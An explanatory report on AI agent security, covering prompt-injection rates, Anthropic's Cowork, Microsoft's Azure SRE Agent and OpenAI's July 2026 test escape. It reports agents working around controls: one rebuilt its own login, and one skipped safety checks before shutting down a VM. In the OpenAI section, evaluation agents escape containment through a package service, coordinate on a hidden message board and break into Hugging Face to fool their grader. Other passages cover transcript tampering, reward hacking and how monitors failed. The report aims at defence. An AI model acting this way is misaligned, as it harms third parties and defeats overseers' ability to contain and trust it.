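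Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Anthropic has since released two more large models, Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, the latter announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on prompt injection tests, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), though it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Small models have improved as well. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes progress in Haiku 5.5, a successor to the model in PromptArmor's main demonstration.

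The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 probably understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. The attacks came from public competitions against other models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't targets, because attackers tailor their attacks to the model they are targeting. The results also depend heavily on which attacks are included. In July, Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, its figure was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results.

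How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding. The gap was much wider for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that no attacks succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts when the model used a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Cowork can click and type in other programs, so the coding figures don't reflect its risk well. Browsers may be safer, since Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on.

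Even if very few attacks succeed, an attacker has good odds of stealing some data, because sending the same email to many people costs almost nothing. If 100,000 agents each read one hostile email and 0.1% of them obey it, about 100 people lose data. Willison complained in 2025 about products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. Fable 5.1 does far better than that, but somebody still has to decide what an agent can reach when an attack succeeds.

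### What the virtual machine hides

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. The isolation that contains Claude in Cowork's virtual machine also prevents this software from inspecting what runs there, so the virtual machine appears as a single program. If Claude ran a script there that collected customer records, the security team could see that the virtual machine was running but not what the script did.

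Administrators can export a record of events from Cowork, but Anthropic accepts that reading it afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. Anthropic also says that Cowork's activity doesn't appear in its audit logs or data exports. Moving the control loop onto the host has presumably made some of the work visible again, since file edits and web requests now happen there. But even a complete log may not reveal a leak, because after a successful prompt injection it shows an ordinary request that the agent had permission to make.

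### What each connector adds

A connector links the agent to another service or program, such as a mailbox or a database. The virtual machine can't limit what the agent does through a connector. Anthropic moved connectors that run on the user's computer out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, they broke when the virtual machine updated, and some couldn't reach the local programs they needed. They now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators can switch them off.

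A company can read a local connector's code and stay on one version, but the operator of a remote connector can change it at any time after the user has approved it. In July 2026 Antipov reported that a third of the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT had changed their permissions within six weeks, without warning to users. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. It advises treating all others as untrusted and running them on invented data first.

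Reviewing a connector doesn't cover the text it brings in. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a project description containing hostile instructions from a stranger. Cowork can inspect what a tool returns before the main model reads it. A small, fast model is enough for this, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the inspection catches everything.

Suppose an employee gives Cowork read-only access to a folder of contracts, with web access off and no connectors. The agent can read private data but can't send it anywhere. The employee then adds a mail connector to look up a client's last message. If the connector can also send mail, strangers can email text to the agent and it can write back, even though the folder is still read-only. A connector that can only read mail would be safer, until someone turns on web access for another task. A company that reviews each request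 separately could have good reason to approve every one and still end up with all three of Willison's conditions.

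## Azure SRE Agent and the move from reading to acting

Someone who adds a connector to Cowork may not notice that it gives the agent a new way to act. Microsoft makes the decision to grant such powers more visible in Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs services running on Azure, its cloud platform. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. When an alarm goes off, the agent reads logs and measurements, looks for the cause and can then carry out a repair, such as restarting an app. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* says the agent's owner should extend its powers through "graduated trust". At first the agent proposes repairs and a person approves them. Once the owner is confident in a particular kind of repair, the agent can make it without approval.

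### Permission levels and run modes

Whether the agent can change something depends on its permissions, which Azure checks, and on its run mode, which determines whether it asks first.

The agent has its own Azure identity, separate from any engineer's. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, this identity has no access until the owner assigns it some resource groups, which are collections of related servers, databases and other resources. The owner also picks a permission level. Reader lets the agent view those resources and query their logs, and Privileged adds roles that let it change them.

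Even at the Reader level, the agent can close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the larger unit that contains the resource groups. Closing the wrong alert wouldn't break a server, but it might delay engineers in finding out about an outage.

Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change, and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards. Suppose a web app named `app-service-prod` has slowed down because it is short of memory, and the agent concludes that a restart would help. The restart would take the app offline for 30 to 60 seconds.

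| Permission level | Run mode | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Review | Asks an administrator to lend it their permissions for the restart |
| Privileged | Review | Proposes the restart, waits for approval, then uses its own permissions |
| Reader | Autonomous | Asks to borrow an administrator's permissions, because its own don't cover restarts |
| Privileged | Autonomous | Restarts the app and reports that it has done so |

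A borrowed permission expires when the operation ends. Until then, the agent acts with an administrator's authority, so safety depends heavily on how carefully the administrator reads the request.

The agent as a whole defaults to Review mode, but each new incident response plan or scheduled task defaults to Autonomous, although Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. Review mode requires approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails and post messages that can't be taken back.

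An owner can add rules that allow particular tools, deny them or ask for approval before they run, but some behave unexpectedly. According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, a tool with an "ask" rule is approved automatically in Autonomous mode. Any user can also add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, and the tool then runs without approval even in Review mode, unless an administrator has denied it everywhere. This appears to let an ordinary user skip an approval that only an administrator could have given. A rule that denies command-line deletion also doesn't cover a Python script that deletes the same resource.

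Even a real approval can be a poor decision. In a Microsoft demonstration, the agent offered three ways to restore an app's connection to its database. The person approved the fastest, which opened the database to the public network, although the agent had marked it as suitable for non-production systems. Nothing was at stake in the demonstration, but an engineer with customers waiting might well make the same choice.

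### The case for controls outside the agent's reach

Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal explain the thinking behind the agent in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). They argue that if every meaningful change needs approval, a person is "still operating the system one click at a time". Standing credentials, which stay valid between tasks, would let the agent act without those approvals, but it would keep its access even when it was mistaken or hijacked. They propose putting the controls where the agent can't read or change them, and then letting it do more on its own.

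Their evidence is four incidents with the agent, none of which involved an attacker:

- Its access token for GitHub expired during a test. It read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk.
- It had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a password in a customer's code and repeated it in its report. It also stored the password in its long-term memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
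- It had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one where shutting down had been safe.

The token incident was possible because the harness, including its login code, was on a disk the agent could read. Microsoft now runs tools and any code the model writes in a small virtual machine, with the harness outside. Mehta and Agarwal write that this machine can reach the internet only through permitted routes, so the agent could still try to upload a screenshot, but the upload would fail. Owners should check their network mode before relying on this, because Microsoft's *Network integration* lists "Unrestricted" as the default and recommends it only for short-term test environments without sensitive data.

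Programs inside the virtual machine also now get placeholders instead of real credentials. These are much like the masked credentials in Claude Code, but each of Microsoft's works only once, for a single tool call, destination and operation. With such limits, an agent could not have deleted PocketOS's database using a token meant for managing its domains.

Microsoft's *Security overview* goes too far in calling credential theft "structurally impossible" under this design. A log or settings file can contain a password in plain text, which is how the agent memorised one. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model sees them, but so far only internally.

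The shutdown is the hardest of the four incidents to prevent, because the agent had permission and used a valid route that the approval policy didn't cover. Mehta and Agarwal say that, for now, the agent in production can read freely, must wait for approval before changing anything and can't delete. They want to replace blanket approval with an independent guard that scores each action on what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is. The agent could then restart a disposable test machine that has clearly stopped responding, but a person would have to approve restarting something critical on incomplete evidence.

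They call this the least settled part of the design, and there is reason for caution. They prefer fixed rules to a model's judgment, but deciding whether evidence justifies a repair takes judgment. Claude Code's classifier often recognised a dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A simpler rule would have been enough for the shutdown, since a program can confirm that all five checks passed recently and block the shutdown if they haven't.

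Mehta and Agarwal would keep human review for "irreversible, high-consequence actions". They also admit to recent gaps. In one, the agent could take a blocked action by using a different tool. In another, an outside tool provider could quietly expand what its tool did after Microsoft had connected it.

### Official guidance on gradual access

Government agencies also recommend widening an agent's access gradually, though they would stop sooner than Mehta and Agarwal. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the Australian edition of the six-agency guidance from May 2026. The agencies advise organisations to deploy agents in phases, increasing access and autonomy as people learn an agent's limits. They recommend evaluating the agent throughout, so that the organisation knows when to expand its access and when to withdraw it after failures. They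 also recommend reducing permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

The agencies say that the people who design or operate a system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Their examples include deleting critical records, opening network connections and resetting systems. They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that restarts a production service by itself is hard to reconcile with that advice, whereas Mehta and Agarwal's guard would allow some restarts. The agencies' advice is crude, since restarting one of twenty identical servers does little harm, but it is a sensible starting point while the guard is unfinished.

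Australia has since gone further. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an OpenAI test that escaped its environment by recommending "autonomy increasing only as confidence and assurance measures mature". Its Information Security Manual had recommended that AI applications flag for approval any actions the organisation had defined as risky. *ISM September 2026 changes* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) replaced this with a recommendation to require human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action.

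Whether an action is "high-impact" depends on whom it affects. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. A company classifying actions by risk could easily rate a gym booking as trivial and overlook its effect on other customers.

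On 20 August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice telling organisations to work out how much autonomy a system needs before deploying it, reassess this regularly, and make sure they can halt the agent immediately (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). In October, three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

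### The steps and the evidence for them

The six agencies set no failure rate or number of tasks that would justify more access. An organisation has to choose its own steps and tests. One reasonable sequence looks like this:

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | View chosen logs and settings | Its diagnoses match causes that engineers later confirm | It collects or reveals data the task didn't need |
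| Propose | Suggest changes for a person to make | Engineers working separately choose the same repair | It relies on missing or invented evidence |
| Write in a test copy | Change a copy that holds no production credentials | Its changes work, and it stops when a check fails | It reaches outside the copy or works around a refusal |
| Change production with approval | Make reversible changes after a person agrees | Results match what the person approved, and the undo works | It makes an unapproved change, or an undo fails |
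| Act alone within limits | Make listed changes to listed systems | Spot checks continue to find no problems | It causes harm, skips a check or gets a new model |

The agent should have no write permission during the reading and proposing steps. A Privileged agent in Review mode also proposes changes, but only the approval software stops it from making them, and the agent that shut down a virtual machine got past its approval policy. If the agent has only Reader permissions, Azure itself blocks the changes. Microsoft takes the same approach to Google's cloud, where the agent's connections start with read access.

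High approval rates are weak evidence that an agent is ready to do more than propose repairs, because people approve by reflex. An organisation could instead have an engineer write down a repair before seeing the agent's, at least for a sample of incidents. Disagreements between the two would then be useful evidence of the agent's reliability, even if the engineer is sometimes wrong.

A test copy is the right place to cause failures deliberately. Testers can cut off the logs after the third safety check, let a token expire or plant a hostile instruction in an error message. These tests recreate Microsoft's incidents, which an agent hasn't faced if all its repairs have gone smoothly. A good result is still incomplete evidence of how the agent will behave in production, partly because test data differs from live data and some models behave differently when they suspect a test.

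Before the agent changes production, someone should try the rollback on the test copy. Adding a server is easy to reverse, but changing a database's structure may not be, and a rollback can't recall a sent message or restore a system it doesn't cover. A person should handle irreversible changes, however well the agent has performed.

An agent can have more independence for some jobs than for others. It might restart staging apps on its own while still only proposing changes to databases, and Microsoft supports this by letting owners set a run mode for each response plan. Limits on what the agent does on its own should cover the number of actions as well as the type. For example, if a service runs on four identical servers and the agent may restart only one an hour, three keep running while somebody notices that the agent was wrong to try restarting them all. The limit has to be enforced outside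 the agent, or the agent may find a way around it.

Owners should reduce an agent's access faster than they expand it, and shouldn't wait for damage before doing so. A wrong diagnosis is an ordinary error and should be added to the failure count. But an agent that creates its own credential, as Microsoft's did, has shown that it will work around a control, so its owner should withdraw write access immediately, even if no harm followed.

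### How much a clean record proves

Microsoft advises owners to watch an agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds they consistently approve to Autonomous. The number of proposals matters much more than the number of weeks, because a busy service might produce thousands in that time and a quiet one only four.

Suppose each task has the same unknown chance *p* of failure, and one task's result doesn't affect another's. The chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

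(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 300 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, an agent that does 200 tasks a day would fail about twice a day. The table assumes 200 tasks a day throughout.

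| Clean tasks | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures at that rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 20 a day | A few hours |
| 300 | about 1% | 2 a day | A day and a half |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 every 5 days | 15 days |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 every 50 days | 150 days |

The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate could be far lower. For a quiet service with four clean tasks, the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough, and the exact formula gives a bound of 53%.

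The customer database example near the start used an assumed rate of one wipe per 10,000 tasks. An agent would need to complete about 30,000 tasks without a wipe to show that it did at least that well. At that company's 1,000 tasks a month, this would take two and a half years. Testing can rule out frequent mistakes fairly quickly, but for rare, damaging ones the company has to rely on backups and limited access.

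An agent's record still counts after one failure. With a single failure in 300 tasks, the bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the agent needs roughly 475 tasks in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%. This method makes sense only for ordinary errors, because an agent that has wiped a database shouldn't get its access back for completing another 175 tasks.

Real records are usually weaker than the formula suggests. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the bound after 300 apparently clean tasks is about 2%. Tasks are also rarely independent. Restarting the same app 300 times for the same memory leak is closer to repeating one success than to running 300 separate tests. If an agent has memory, past successes can also affect its later decisions. Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine without finishing its checks, partly because its memory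 included a case where shutting one down had been safe.

### Why the record doesn't carry over

If an agent has read 10,000 logs without trouble but has made no changes, *n* is zero and the formula allows any failure rate up to 100%. Its reading gives some evidence, mainly about whether it understands the system, but it can diagnose a problem correctly and still get the repair wrong in many ways. It might make mistakes that are impossible while it only reads, such as picking the wrong server, repeating a command that has already worked or stopping halfway through.

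Mistakes are also easier to miss when the agent only reads. If it misreads a log and an engineer finds the real cause, the team may record the incident as a success. If the agent automatically attempts a repair based on the same misreading, it could take down a healthy service.

Records that mix read-only calls with changes need to be separated for the same reason. If 3% of an agent's tool calls change something, 10,000 clean calls include only about 300 changes, so the upper bound on the failure rate for changes is 1%, not the 0.03% calculated from all 10,000 calls. Most of those 300 may be restarts, with hardly any database changes.

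The record of an agent's past failures is less useful after a model update, because those failures came from a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. A newer model may make fewer mistakes overall and still fail at a task its predecessor handled well. It may also be better at getting around restrictions. The six agencies advise retesting agents when their models, tools or access change.

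This is a practical problem for agents that handle few tasks. Anthropic released large models in September and November 2026. A company that switched models at that pace, every two months, and gave its agent 20 tasks a day would collect about 1,200 results for each version. That is enough to bound the failure rate at 0.25% at best, which is far above one in 10,000.

The company can test each new version on several hundred recorded incidents, without letting it change anything, and compare its proposals with the old version's and with the causes engineers eventually found. This could restore the evidence for reading and proposing within a day. The evidence for writing has to come from changes the new version makes in a test copy, including in runs where checks fail, while the old version or a person continues to handle production.

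## The OpenAI test environment that failed in July 2026

Retesting each new model in a test copy is safe only if the copy is sealed off from everything else. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and it wasn't the target of any of the exercises they had to solve.

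### What OpenAI meant to isolate

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. Each task gives the agent a target program and identifies the weakness to use. The agent succeeds by retrieving a "flag", data it should be able to get only by breaking into the target. OpenAI runs tests like this before releasing a model, to find out how dangerous its hacking skills are and what safeguards it needs.

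In OpenAI's products, classifiers block high-risk hacking requests. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it said it had switched the classifiers off to measure the models' maximum ability. This makes sense for a test, because with the classifiers on, a model that could complete a task but got blocked would score the same as one that couldn't, and OpenAI might release it with safeguards that were too weak. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products and without Codex's automatic review, so containment depended almost entirely on the test environment.

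OpenAI describes the environment in a technical report from August 2026. Each agent worked in its own container, which was meant to isolate it from the internet, the rest of OpenAI's network and the other agents. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they needed software packages, the ready-made code that most programs build on. OpenAI let them request packages from an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Artifactory downloaded the packages from the internet and kept copies.

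The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a program that did. Cowork's allowlist had a similar weakness, since a destination the agent needed for one function also offered others. Many of the agents' environments also shared a single Artifactory credential. OpenAI had issued it for downloading packages, but the agents could also use it to leave files for one another without exploiting any flaw.

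### From the first note to the restart

The problems began during training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't open. It tried to get online through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file about proteins and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Agents that found these notes began to leave their own, and the notes became a message board.

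| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note | Did not notice |
| Late May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | One team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Rebuilt it, which erased the messages |
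| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Investigated an alert and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the evaluation down | Connected the two incidents, then disclosed them |

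The alert on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion. A monitoring tool had detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI's report gives no reason. Perhaps the scanning looked normal for a test of hacking ability, even though the agents were scanning the wrong network.

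The outage in July led to a more serious response. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, so they shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. The rebuilt service no longer gave new workloads the shared credential. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached a public website.

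OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the agents could still send requests to a service with internet access. They found another flaw in that service, which neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about, and a way to leave messages without the old credential. Erasing the board had removed the earlier messages but not what the main model had learned, since OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the first board and the internet access were available.

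The people in charge of the July response didn't know what the other team had seen in late May. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could", which seems fairer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company.

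### The intrusion and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used these credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

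Fortune (2026) reports Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An agent loses very little when an attempt fails, and every successful attempt can help all the others. Hugging Face says the attack began on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's date for the first breach, presumably because Hugging Face counts the earlier attempts.

Most of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

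On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials in OpenAI's network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the machines that Artifactory ran on.

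On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement the next day.

That first announcement said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true for OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems six days before OpenAI's alert. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, since the company didn't know about the breach for about a week.

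### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360, can't be broken into through the named weakness. That is more than the number of unsolved tasks, so models have presumably broken into some of these targets by a different route. OpenAI's grader would have accepted that because it checked only the flag.

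The agents also took part in the message board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning effort, meaning more text to think in before answering. Some were allowed far more than any customer can buy. The effects of task difficulty and reasoning effort are hard to separate, because an agent stuck on an impossible task uses more of its allowance, and any agent that runs longer has more time to come across the board. The two incidents in May are separate evidence that blocked tasks matter, since both began when an agent needed a file it had no permitted way to get.

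Training probably made this worse. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on, especially when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. Some earned rewards for it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. This kind of training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so the model became more likely to try it again.

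OpenAI had also trained the main model, an internal research model never meant for release, to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a much smaller part. Persistence and collaboration are useful in ordinary work, but in an environment with hundreds of impossible tasks and an accidental message board, they gave the agents a reason to look for a way out and the means to share it.

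### The independent investigation

OpenAI invited two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board, where roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model.

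Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

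The investigators looked closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly looking for information about the grader, and about 30% were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the agents, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail.

OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks. A stricter grader would have stopped the evaluation from giving them credit for cheating, but it would not have prevented the attack, because the agents already thought they were facing one.

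The agents' instructions told them to use only the named weakness, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. As in Lemkin's code freeze, the limit was text in the model's input, but these agents were also reading thousands of messages from other agents that contradicted it.

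Some of those messages worked like orders. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's servers would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A few agents refused, including one that read the board, called the activity clearly unethical and left. These refusals made little difference because hundreds of other agents carried on.

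Wijk and colleagues describe serious limits to their investigation. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact confidential details, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their remit didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards and remedies, and they didn't see its technical report before publication. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made several errors, and one of its write-ups was misleading because it didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they can't rule that out.

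The two reports also seem to disagree about whether the agents tampered with records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and all of the alterations appear to have been small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors use a different log from the transcripts that the investigators received. Whether they do matters because monitors can miss what an agent did if the records they read have been altered.

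### Tests of the missing safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards it had left out would have helped. It reports encouraging results for all four.

OpenAI's product classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe, since ExploitGym requires hacking. They would probably have blocked many of the permitted attempts too, and the evaluation would no longer have measured what OpenAI wanted to know.

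**Product instructions and harness.** OpenAI built a new test of how often agents attack systems outside their task. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. The damage might have fallen much less, because a single agent found the 14 credentials and the first way to extract private data, and hundreds of others reused its work.

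**Automatic review.** In preliminary experiments, Codex's reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tried it on.

A model's chain of thought is the text in which it reasons before it acts. OpenAI was already using a second model to check this text in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

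The monitoring result is the most impressive of the four, but hindsight weakens it the most. OpenAI says it improved the monitor's ability to spot the behaviour in this incident "using the hindsight of our investigation", and the improved monitor was then tested on the same incident. The result shows that the monitor would recognise this incident if it happened again, but not how well it would recognise a different one. A better test would run the improved monitor, without further changes, on incidents that nobody used to improve it.

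A test on recorded runs also can't show how the agents would have reacted to being blocked, because a flagged agent in the recording carries on as before. A blocked agent might have tried something else or warned the others on the message board. When OpenAI closed one route to the internet in early July, the agents found another within days.

OpenAI also did not report how many false alarms the monitor would raise. An evaluation like this one launches tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have 200 false alarms to review, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each. People who face that many false alarms start to dismiss alarms quickly. They can also misjudge a correct one, as the on-call staff did on 27 June.

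### The remedies

OpenAI announced its remedies in August. Some were in place by then, and others were still in development. The table lists the main remedies and the failures they address.

| What failed | Remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke out of their containers | Run risky code in virtual machines | A flaw in the virtual machine software |
| Getting past one set of network controls was enough to reach the internet | Two independent layers of network isolation | One mistake that affects both layers |
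| A shared service gave the agents an indirect route out | Remove, restrict or isolate shared services | Someone adds a new service with internet access |
| Staff let a suspicious run continue, and later took hours to stop one | Tools that halt a whole class of runs, and a 30-minute rule | Staff wrongly decide that an alert is false |

On 9 July, two agents broke out of their containers and gained full control of the machines the containers ran on. OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by a model to run in a virtual machine, which is more strongly isolated than a container. It is also isolating software that a model's output could compromise, which would include a package service. Virtual machines alone would probably not have protected Hugging Face, because agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory on 8 July.

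One of the two layers of network isolation belongs to the sandbox, and the other to the cluster that the sandbox runs on. If each layer failed in one attack out of 100, and the failures were independent, both would fail together in one out of 10,000. But if both layers allow traffic to the same package service, an agent that takes over that service gets past both. OpenAI's outbound network controls refused a connection from one of the agents that broke out on 9 July. The agent then went through Artifactory.

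The second layer is therefore worth having because it bans indirect routes. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment completely after the incident. High-risk workloads may no longer reach the internet even through another service, though some can use a store of saved internet content when their work requires it. That store will need careful checking, because in May agents used an earlier web cache, which was meant for reading, to create a repository on Hugging Face.

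OpenAI also wants to stop agents from changing the boundaries that contain them. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials set up new connections in OpenAI's cloud that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A firewall gives little protection if the program behind it can rewrite its rules, which is why Microsoft also moved its controls out of its agent's reach.

OpenAI is building tools that can find and stop every run of a particular type, model or task. The clean-up showed the need for these tools, because staff had reported by 23 July that all workloads using the main model's family were off, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

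The 30-minute rule deals with the mistake of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within that time that the alert is false. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of reasoning in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, so alerts should come sooner. It is working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds.

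None of these measures changes the agents' incentive to escape. Deleting the 198 unsolved tasks would remove much of that incentive, but it would also make the evaluation less useful, because a model that solves one of them has gained an ability that OpenAI needs to know about. OpenAI is instead training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken, and rewarding them for correctly identifying such tasks. If the reward is too easy to earn, a model could learn to call hard tasks impossible, and the evaluation would underestimate its abilities. Setting the reward properly requires knowing which tasks can be solved, and failed attempts alone don't show that a task is impossible.

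## Tests that reached real systems at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

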